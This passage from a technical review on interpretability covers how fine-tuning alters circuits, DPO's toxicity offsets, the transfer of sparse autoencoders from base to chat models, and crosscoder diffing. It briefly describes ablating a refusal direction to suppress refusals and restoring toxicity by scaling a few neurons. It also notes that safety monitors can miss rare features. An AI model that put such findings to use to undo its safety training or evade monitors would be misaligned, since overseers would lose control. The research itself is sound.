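- At least one Backup Name Mover began to act as a Name Mover even with the main ones intact. Its direct contribution to the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

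The new heads mattered most early in training. After three epochs they accounted for 2.2 of the new circuit's logit difference of 11.50, or about 19%. After 100 epochs they accounted for only 0.41 of 26.65, and the original circuit accounted for nearly all of the difference. The Negative Name Movers also grew stronger, although they oppose the correct answer.

These gains reflect the model's confidence more than its ability. At a logit difference of 11.56, the correct name is already about 100,000 times as probable as the wrong one, so the model had little left to learn about this task, and it isn't surprising that it needed no new mechanism.

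Fine-tuning on incorrect data can also break a mechanism. Chhabra and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 on prompts that ended with a random name, such as "Stephanie" where "Rebecca" would be correct. After three epochs, the Name Movers had lost their ability to copy the correct name, though the model's output still favoured it slightly. The damage was mostly confined to components of the original circuit, and the original mechanisms came back after a few epochs of training on correct data.

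### Wrappers over old capabilities

A capability can also seem to disappear while most of the mechanism behind it remains. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers whose training data they controlled completely. They count a capability as present if a linear readout at some layer gives the correct output, even if the model's answers no longer depend on that capability.

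In their main experiment, they pretrained a model on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model that could already count *a* could get every training example right by counting *a* and adding one.

When *b* had been rare in pretraining, the model used this shortcut. Its accuracy on counting *a* collapsed, but the ability was still there. At the smaller of two learning rates, Jain and colleagues restored much of that accuracy by deleting only 5 to 15 neurons, while accuracy on the new task fell. They call a small, localised change on top of an existing capability a wrapper.

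They also measured how quickly the old capability returned in further training, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If *b* had been common in pretraining, the model relearned to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, this took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining, and then had to learn *a*, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The advantage over the comparison model was therefore large when *b* had been common but fairly modest when it had been rare, which is the case where the wrapper appeared.

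Language models trained on short children's stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best, at two learning rates, and for a control model pretrained on stories without twists.

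| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster, but the evidence for this is weak. Nearly all the percentages in the paper's results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The other two fine-tuning methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so they had hardly removed the behaviour. The probe results are more convincing. At the lower learning rate, none of the methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists from the models' intermediate layers. The probes were refitted, though, so the direction representing this information may still have changed.

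### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text and then examined its MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(*h*) = *m*₁*u*₁ + *m*₂*u*₂ + …, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ·*h*)

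The key vector *k*ᵢ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the neuron writes the value vector *u*ᵢ to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative numbers or values near zero.

A linear probe trained to separate toxic comments from harmless ones did so with 94% accuracy. Many of the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction made swear words or insults more probable, and subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations made the model's text less toxic.

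Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced the average toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons could still promote toxic words, but they activated less because the residual stream had shifted away from the inputs that activate them. This shift was fairly consistent, and the paper calls it an offset.

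The offset came from many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on a given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO changes its value vector by *d*, its output changes by −0.1*d*, in the opposite direction to *d*. Thousands of these tiny output changes add up to the offset.

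To test whether the old behaviour was still available, Lee and colleagues made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times as long. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO, and the change barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

A constant offset in the activations would shift all of a frozen linear readout's scores equally, so its original threshold could misclassify more inputs even though its AUC would stay the same.

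Lee and colleagues contrast these distributed changes with the localised wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. They conjecture that preference training spreads its changes out because of the KL term, which discourages the model from moving far from the original. There is some reason to doubt this. A KL penalty doesn't by itself favour many small weight changes over a few large ones, and removing it made little difference to the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The tasks and models in the Lee and Jain studies also differ in many other ways.

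### Which neurons do the work?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their averages in the DPO-trained version. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

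| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Most of the reduction must therefore come from somewhere else. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all neurons had shifted a little. Between 52% and 58% of them wrote less along the toxic direction than before and the rest wrote more, which produced a net reduction.

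They divided the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups together gave at least 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in every model, and more than the full reduction in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is strong evidence that DPO reduces toxicity through a large part of the MLP layers. It is weaker evidence that the four groups are meaningful units, because together they contain every neuron that changed in the helpful direction, more than half of all the neurons.

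Another experiment avoids that problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues raised or lowered the activation of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. This matched DPO's reduction in Llama and exceeded it in the other three models, though one measure of text quality got slightly worse.

Both papers found that DPO barely changed the value vectors and that many small shifts together reduced toxicity. They disagree about whether those shifts work mainly by keeping toxic neurons from activating. The experiment with seven key vectors doesn't settle this, because it shows only that strongly activating those neurons is enough to make the model toxic again. DPO could still have reduced toxicity mostly by other means.

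Lee and colleagues generated the toxic examples for DPO by pushing GPT-2 along the direction of their own probe, and Yang and colleagues trained on the same pairs. In both papers, DPO may therefore have acted along that direction more than it would have with examples written by people.

### Tasks the base model does badly

The main challenge to this picture comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They point out that earlier studies fine-tuned on general data rather than on the task, or used tasks that the base model could already do. For example, GPT-2 gets about 98% on indirect object identification. In practice, though, developers often fine-tune a model because it does a task badly.

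The tasks were arithmetic problems, number sequences, least common multiples and simple linear functions. The main model, Pythia-1.4B, started with accuracies between 9.9% and 46.9%, and fine-tuning with LoRA improved them greatly. For example, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 92.7% on sequences and from 9.9% to 69.7% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500.

Wang and colleagues found circuits by scoring edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The score estimates how much the model's output would change if the edge carried the activation from an altered prompt. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, repeated this at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, and measured the change in the circuit at each step as a share of its original size.

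The connections between components (edges) changed two to three times as much as the components (nodes). Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed nearly the same. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with full fine-tuning, with two alternatives to LoRA, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They conclude that fine-tuning on these tasks forms new circuits, mainly by rewiring existing components.

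Edge changes seem to identify layers that matter for learning. Giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers with the most edge changes resulted in 92.2% accuracy on sequences, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the same extra rank. The advantage was smaller on the other tasks, and only half a percentage point on multiplication and division.

The comparison between edges and nodes is less informative than it looks, because a head stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one important edge. A head with 50 edges could lose 49 of them and still count as unchanged. Some difference between the two rates of change would therefore appear even if edges were added and removed at random.

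It is also unclear what the "before" circuit does. Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour, and the base model mostly gives wrong answers. On addition up to 500 it is wrong nine times out of ten, and its circuit is the set of edges that produces those answers. Fine-tuning would have to change something in that circuit to produce correct answers.

### Does prior competence explain the difference?

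Fine-tuning may strengthen a mechanism where a good one exists and build or rewire one where it doesn't, which would reconcile these results. The base models' accuracies fit this explanation. GPT-2 started at about 98% on indirect object identification, and its original circuit accounted for nearly all of its performance after fine-tuning. Llama-7B started at 66% on the box task, and its circuit explained most but not all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Pythia started below 47%, and its circuits changed extensively. Direct training on the task isn't enough to explain Pythia's changes, because Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 directly on its task, for up to 100 epochs.

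However, the studies measure change differently. The circuits that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B and Goat-7B share 54 of the 193 heads that appear in either, an overlap of only 28%. On a purely structural measure, that would look like a new circuit, but they call it the same mechanism because the heads in each group do the same job in both models. Wang and colleagues didn't test what individual heads do, so some of the new edges they found may also extend an existing mechanism.

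A model that fails at a task can still have many of the parts it needs, which fine-tuning can build on. Before fine-tuning, Pythia's accuracy on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 was 0.9%. Yet the top 1,000 edges for these problems included 470 of the top 1,000 from the combined circuits for the one-step tasks. By comparison, the addition and multiplication circuits shared 357 edges. Steering experiments suggest that reasoning training likewise reuses directions from the base model.

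A cleaner test would apply the same method to both kinds of task. Researchers could measure edge changes in GPT-2 as it trains on indirect object identification, and use cross-model patching to see what the rewired heads do in the arithmetic models. The addition tasks that Wang and colleagues used could also help, since Pythia's accuracy before fine-tuning falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger. They report that the edges in the fine-tuned circuits also become more concentrated as the numbers grow, but it is unclear whether this is a larger or smaller change.

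Of the experiments here, only the one by Jain and colleagues varied prior competence directly, by controlling how often the model saw the letter *b* in pretraining. Their results partly support the explanation. With enough earlier practice, the model improved its existing ability to count *b* and largely kept its ability to count *a*. With little practice and the shortcut available, it put a wrapper on its ability to count *a*, which was only loosely related to the task. A model with little practice learned to count *b* properly only when the shortcut sometimes failed and the learning rate was high enough.

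In most settings, their refitted probes could recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the pretrained one. Accuracy fell only when little earlier practice with *b* was combined with the higher learning rate, which suggests that readouts are most at risk under those conditions.

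## Sparse autoencoders moved from base models to chat models

Circuit studies examine one task at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a broader view because it is trained to reconstruct all of a model's activations at one layer, whatever the task. If an SAE trained on a base model (a base SAE) can also reconstruct the chat model's activations, the directions it learned still describe most of what the chat model represents at that layer. Base SAEs could do this for most of the model pairs researchers tested, though with more error than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves (chat SAEs).

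### Two SAEs trained on the same model

Two SAEs often learn different latents even when trained on the same model, which is a problem for the more obvious method of training one SAE on each model and seeing which latents match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

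On an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, had earlier reported 53% for the same layer of Pythia, so the exact figure isn't very stable. When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one still had no match in any of the other eight.

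Latents without a close match can still be meaningful. One latent in an SAE trained on Pythia fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was matched with, in an SAE trained on the same model with a different seed, had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on fragments of longer words. So if a base SAE and a chat SAE shared 30% of their latents, that alone would not be evidence that the two models differ.

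This noise floor depends on the SAE. Wider dictionaries overlap less, and longer training increases the overlap. SAEs that penalise the total size of the latents are more stable than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents on each token. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that used smaller dictionaries of the older, penalised kind and found that more than 90% of latents matched across seeds in GPT-2. The latents that fire least often are the most likely to have no match, so rare features are especially hard to track by comparing dictionaries.

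Starting SAEs from the same point creates the opposite bias. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The team told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same seed, so some matches between those SAEs may come from the seed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) started each chat SAE from the finished base SAE and then trained it on answers that the chat model had written. This speeds up training and lets researchers compare the two SAEs latent by latent, but a latent might stay close to its old direction only because training started there. A crosscoder is instead a single dictionary trained on both models, and researchers have used crosscoders to look for latents that only the chat model uses.

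### The transfer test

A transfer test avoids the seed problem by applying one fixed dictionary to both models:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer.
2. Run the chat model on some text up to that layer, and replace each activation *h* with the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ*.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how well the model predicts each next token.
4. Repeat with an SAE trained on the chat model, which shows how much error to expect without any transfer.

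The loss is the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss added is the loss with the reconstruction minus the loss without it. Many papers convert this into a percentage:

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_clean)

Here *L*_clean is the model's ordinary loss, *L*_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and *L*_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

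Variance explained compares the activations themselves and ignores the model's predictions:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h*_mean‖²)

An SAE that always returned the average activation, *h*_mean, would score zero. Lieberum and colleagues use this version but report the unexplained fraction. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the squared length of *h* instead, which gives higher scores when all activations have a large part in common. If that common part made up half the average squared length, an SAE that missed 30% of the variance would score 85% instead of 70%. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

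The number of latents active per token is also useful to know, because an SAE can partly make up for unsuitable directions by activating more latents.

### Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B

Early transfer tests in 2024 covered Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat version. All the SAEs read the residual stream at a middle layer, and their training text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. The results for Mistral-7B on text from the Pile, leaving out a few tokens with extreme activations, were:

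| Activations from | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Base model | Chat model | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Chat model | Base model | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model's activations, the base SAE recovers 98.85% of the loss, almost as much as the chat SAE's 99.01%. But loss recovered is measured against a very lenient baseline, the model's loss with the activation set to zero. That loss is 10.37, the same as guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. An SAE that added 1.0 to the loss would still recover about 88%.

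The SAEs differ more in variance explained, with 60.9% for the base SAE and 69.2% for the chat SAE. The base SAE's squared error is about a quarter higher, even though it uses more latents.

The loss reflects only errors that affect the model's predictions on the test text, while variance explained counts every error by its size, whether or not later layers use that part of the activation. A readout may depend on a direction that hardly affects next-token prediction, and an SAE could miss that direction completely while barely increasing the loss. The lower variance explained is therefore a better warning than the loss for frozen readouts.

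If fine-tuning only added features, the chat SAE should work well on the base model, while the base SAE should work poorly on the chat model. Qwen fits this pattern. Its chat SAE explains 4.5 percentage points less variance than its base SAE on the base model, and its base SAE explains 16.9 points less than its chat SAE on the chat model. Mistral shows the reverse, with a gap of 15.5 points on the base model and 8.3 on the chat model. Each comparison used one SAE per model, so some of the difference could come from random seeds.

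The Qwen results also show that added loss can be a misleading measure of how well an SAE transfers. On the chat model's activations, the base SAE explained less variance than the chat SAE (59.2% against 76.1%) but added less loss (0.24 against 0.43). A likely reason is that chat training had made Qwen worse at predicting text from the Pile, raising its loss from 2.29 to 2.99. The base SAE may remove some of what chat training added to the activations, which would bring the model's predictions closer to the base model's.

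Lieberum and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Inserting a base SAE sometimes improved the chat model's predictions of the text in user prompts. They explain that post-training doesn't train a model to predict what users write, so it can get worse at this. A low added loss on such text therefore doesn't show that an SAE has preserved what is specific to the chat model.

Answers written by the chat model make a fairer test. On answers to about 50 instructions, the base SAE added 0.33 to Mistral's loss and the chat SAE added 0.30. For Qwen, the figures were 0.69 and 0.58. The base SAEs still did nearly as well as the chat SAEs, but even the chat SAEs raised the loss considerably. Mistral's loss on its own answers was only 0.16 without an SAE, so either SAE roughly tripled it. Both were trained on the Pile, which contains little text of this kind.

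Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with 1,024 answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base SAEs again added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs, but the difference in unexplained variance was bigger. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly old features fire and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. Missing these new features would increase the unexplained variance but hardly change the loss. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't identify the new features or check that they exist. They trained their chat SAEs on ordinary documents with chat formatting around them, so SAEs trained on real conversations might show a larger gap.

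### Tokens with extreme activations

The Mistral and Qwen figures exclude tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long. These are fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and, in Mistral, newlines. The cut-off for Mistral was a length of 200, compared with an average of 64.

An SAE trained on one model reconstructs the other model's extreme activations very badly. These activations occur on only a few tokens, but squared error gives them a huge weight. Including them lowers the share of variance that the base SAE explains in Mistral's chat activations from 60.9% to 32.2%. For Qwen, the share falls from 59.2% to −160.2%, which is much worse than always guessing the average activation.

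A short period of extra training on the chat model's activations fixed most of this. The fine-tuned Mistral SAE saw 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million that went into training an SAE from scratch, and the Qwen one saw 2.5 million. The results on chat activations, with the extreme tokens included, were:

| SAE | Loss added, Mistral | Variance explained, Mistral | Loss added, Qwen | Variance explained, Qwen |
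|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 0.14 | 32.2% | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Base SAE after brief fine-tuning | 0.11 | 65.4% | 0.39 | 74.2% |
| Chat SAE trained from scratch | 0.08 | 69.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |

This is useful in practice, since training an SAE takes a lot of compute and developers release many fine-tuned versions of each base model. The fine-tuning used less than a hundredth of the data needed to train from scratch, but its batches were only 256 tokens, so the Mistral SAE still received about 20,000 updates, compared with roughly 195,000 when training from scratch. The small amount of data therefore doesn't show that the base dictionary was already nearly right. The tests also didn't measure whether the latents kept their meanings during fine-tuning.

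### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

Transfer failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, even without the extreme tokens. The base SAE added 6.99 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.06 for the chat SAE. The base SAE's variance explained was −1,499%, so its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. In the other direction, the chat SAE activated almost 7,000 of its 32,768 latents on a typical token from the base model, compared with 60 on the chat model.

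The usual explanation for the Gemma SAE's failure on the chat model is that the base and chat models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. That doesn't tell us whether features rotated, changed in strength or appeared for the first time. The tests didn't include fine-tuning the SAE, which might have shown how much its dictionary had to change to work.

A smaller replication found the same contrast in models specialised in one subject. It applied a base SAE for Mistral-7B to a version trained on mathematics, and a base SAE for Gemma v1 2B to a version trained on Python code. The SAE added 0.16 to the loss in the mathematics model, almost the same as in base Mistral. In the Python model, it added 4.21, compared with 0.51 in base Gemma. But the Python model was trained from the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, so most of that increase was probably already present in the chat model.

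The replication also compared the values of about 1,000 individual latents in the base and fine-tuned models on the same text. The average correlation per latent was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, though about 10% of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8. Some latents can therefore keep working when the SAE as a whole fails, and an SAE that does well overall may still contain latents that have stopped working.

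Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations takes little compute and would have predicted the outcome. Their average cosine similarity was close to 1 for Mistral but only 0.66 for Gemma.

The failure doesn't extend to the next generation of Gemma. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested a Gemma Scope SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, a difference of less than 3%. But both increases are large enough to cut the probability of a typical correct token by more than half, so an SAE this inaccurate could miss many of the same things in both models.

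Farrell and colleagues provide some better evidence that individual latents kept their meaning. They chose latents of the base SAE that fire on text about biology. Whenever one fired in the chat model, they set it to a large negative value, and the model got more questions about hazardous biology wrong. Pushing along the directions of random latents had a much weaker effect and made the model's general predictions worse. The directions learned from the base model therefore still had a specific effect in the chat model.

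### Different latents on the same tokens

A fixed SAE can reconstruct two models' activations about equally well while using different latents for each. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning usually works this way, with the dictionary staying relevant while its latents start to fire in different contexts or with different strengths.

One study trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at once. Running these SAEs on chat conversations instead of pretraining text, still with the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. Most of the error that a base SAE makes on a chat model's conversations may therefore come from unfamiliar text rather than from changes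 to the model.

The Qwen2.5 models showed very little loss of quality from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, some base models are already partly chat models, and good transfer in those models is weaker evidence that post-training generally changes features little.

To see which latents fired, they ran both versions of each model on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each version, the two versions shared between 18 and 67.

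This shows that good transfer doesn't require the two models' activations to be the same. It is weaker evidence that familiar features changed function. Galichin and colleagues chose the tokens where the models differed most, and even a small change in input may cause a TopK SAE to replace many of its weaker active latents. A fair comparison would have to measure how many latents are replaced after a random change of the same size.

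They also checked whether the SAE captured what was new in the chat activations. Its squared error on a chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. The SAE therefore captured something that the base activation lacked, but the remaining error is large enough that it could also contain new features.

#### The case of refusal

Refusal makes a good test because chat models often refuse harmful requests and base models seldom do. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They tried to rebuild this direction from latents of the base SAE. They ranked the latents by how much more they fired on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and took the top 64 for the chat model and the top 64 for the base model. Only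 five latents were in both sets.

The combined direction from the chat model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's set. Removing the chat-model direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, which matched the effect of removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the base-model direction reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-model direction to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, while adding the base-model direction almost never did.

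The base SAE therefore contains directions that can control refusal in the chat model, and different latents respond to harmful requests before and after chat training. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The base model also has no chat template, so the two models received the prompts in different formats, and this could have changed which latents fired.

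The SAE has 65,536 directions for a space of 2,304 dimensions, so combinations of its latents can approximate directions that no single latent represents. Rebuilding part of a chat model's direction from such a combination doesn't show that the base model had a feature for it. These results therefore don't establish the stronger claim in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning recombines old concepts rather than learning new ones.

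### Features that an average can miss

Transfer scores are averages over many tokens, so they barely reflect features that seldom fire. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the total. If a base SAE missed it completely, variance explained would fall from 60.90% to 60.89%. Even if missing the feature added 1.0 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by only 0.001, far less than the difference between any two SAEs in the Mistral table. Weak features also have little effect on variance explained, even if they fire often, because a feature's contribution to variance depends on the square of its size.

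The transfer tests mostly used ordinary text, in which many of the concepts that safety monitors are meant to detect are rare. A better test for one concept would run the base and chat models on examples of that concept and compare the relevant latent's values.

The averages also combine the effects of every post-training method used on the chat model, so these tests can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. Researchers can separate them by applying the same SAE throughout a reinforcement-learning run.

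Like a frozen readout, a transfer test can't detect a change in how later layers use a direction. Each model's own later layers process the reconstruction, so a base SAE could pass every part of the test even if the same direction leads to a refusal in the chat model and an answer in the base model.

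## Crosscoders trained on two models at once

A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models' activations for the same text, which avoids the problem of matching latents between separately trained SAEs. Each latent has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 and used them for model diffing, the search for internal differences between two models.

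Most latents are shared between the base and chat models that researchers have compared with crosscoders. The original method greatly overstated how many latents were new in the chat model. But a shared latent can still have a different direction in each model, so the high proportion of shared latents is weaker evidence than it seems that the features stayed the same.

### One encoder and two decoders

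Both models read the same text, which gives two activations for each token at a chosen layer, *h*_base and *h*_chat. The encoder combines them into one value for each latent *j*:

*f*ⱼ = ReLU(*e*ⱼ,base · *h*_base + *e*ⱼ,chat · *h*_chat + *b*ⱼ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Two decoders then use the same values to reconstruct the two activations:

*ĥ*_base = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ,base + *b*_base

*ĥ*_chat = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ,chat + *b*_chat

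Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss for each token as

loss = ‖*h*_base − *ĥ*_base‖² + ‖*h*_chat − *ĥ*_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ,base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,chat‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, the crosscoder's version of the size penalty in an SAE. It adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which produces latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Deleting the base direction lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would use the combined length, √(1² + 0.1²), which the same deletion would lower by only 0.005. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes much more strongly toward removing weak directions completely.

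Researchers sort the latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / max(‖*d*_chat‖, ‖*d*_base‖)]

Δ runs from 0, when a latent's chat direction has zero length, to 1, when its base direction does. A latent counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. In a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. Δ does not depend on the angle between the two directions.

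### How many latents are shared?

Lindsey and colleagues found that latents formed three clusters, one specific to the base model, one specific to the fine-tuned model and one shared by both. In a similar comparison of models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model.

Public models also show the three clusters, though less evenly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They counted about 225 chat-specific latents and 60 base-specific ones. Minder and colleagues recounted them with the cut-offs above and trained two larger crosscoders on the same pair of models, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents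 instead of penalising their size.

| Crosscoder | All latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

The remaining latents fall between the categories. Shared latents make up 89% of the first dictionary, 73% of the second and 85% of the third. The number of chat-only latents varies far more, from 134 to 3,176, although every row uses the same two models.

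Some of this variation comes from the training text. Kissane and colleagues left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. Many chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers in that format, so their crosscoder had less chance to learn those latents. But the gap between 3,176 and 134 chat-only latents comes from the way each crosscoder enforces sparsity.

### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

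Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model also has the concept.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a weak but real base direction to zero. To see why, take a latent that contributes a fixed amount along its own direction whenever it fires. If the true contribution in one model is *C* and the crosscoder reconstructs *c* of it, the loss along that direction is

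(*C* − *c*)² + λ*c*

This is smallest when *c* = *C* − λ/2, or when *c* = 0 if *C* is less than λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models' contributions, which can reduce the smaller one to zero.

If λ is 4 and a concept contributes 4 to the chat model's activation and 1.8 to the base model's, the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Δ is then 1, so the latent looks chat-only, even though the concept is 45% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

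The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two latents for one concept. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, with a penalty of λ(*c* + *c*), or with a base-only and a chat-only latent that fire together, with a penalty of λ*c* + λ*c*. Both options have the same penalty and the same reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

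Decoupling can even let the dictionary use fewer latents when the two models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. Describing this accurately takes three latents, one for inputs where both models use the concept and one each for inputs where only one model does, but the L1 crosscoder gets the same loss with two.

The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In these pairs, post-training seems to have changed when the model uses a direction more than it changed the direction itself. A frozen readout could still detect the concept, but it would fire on different inputs.

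### Latent scaling

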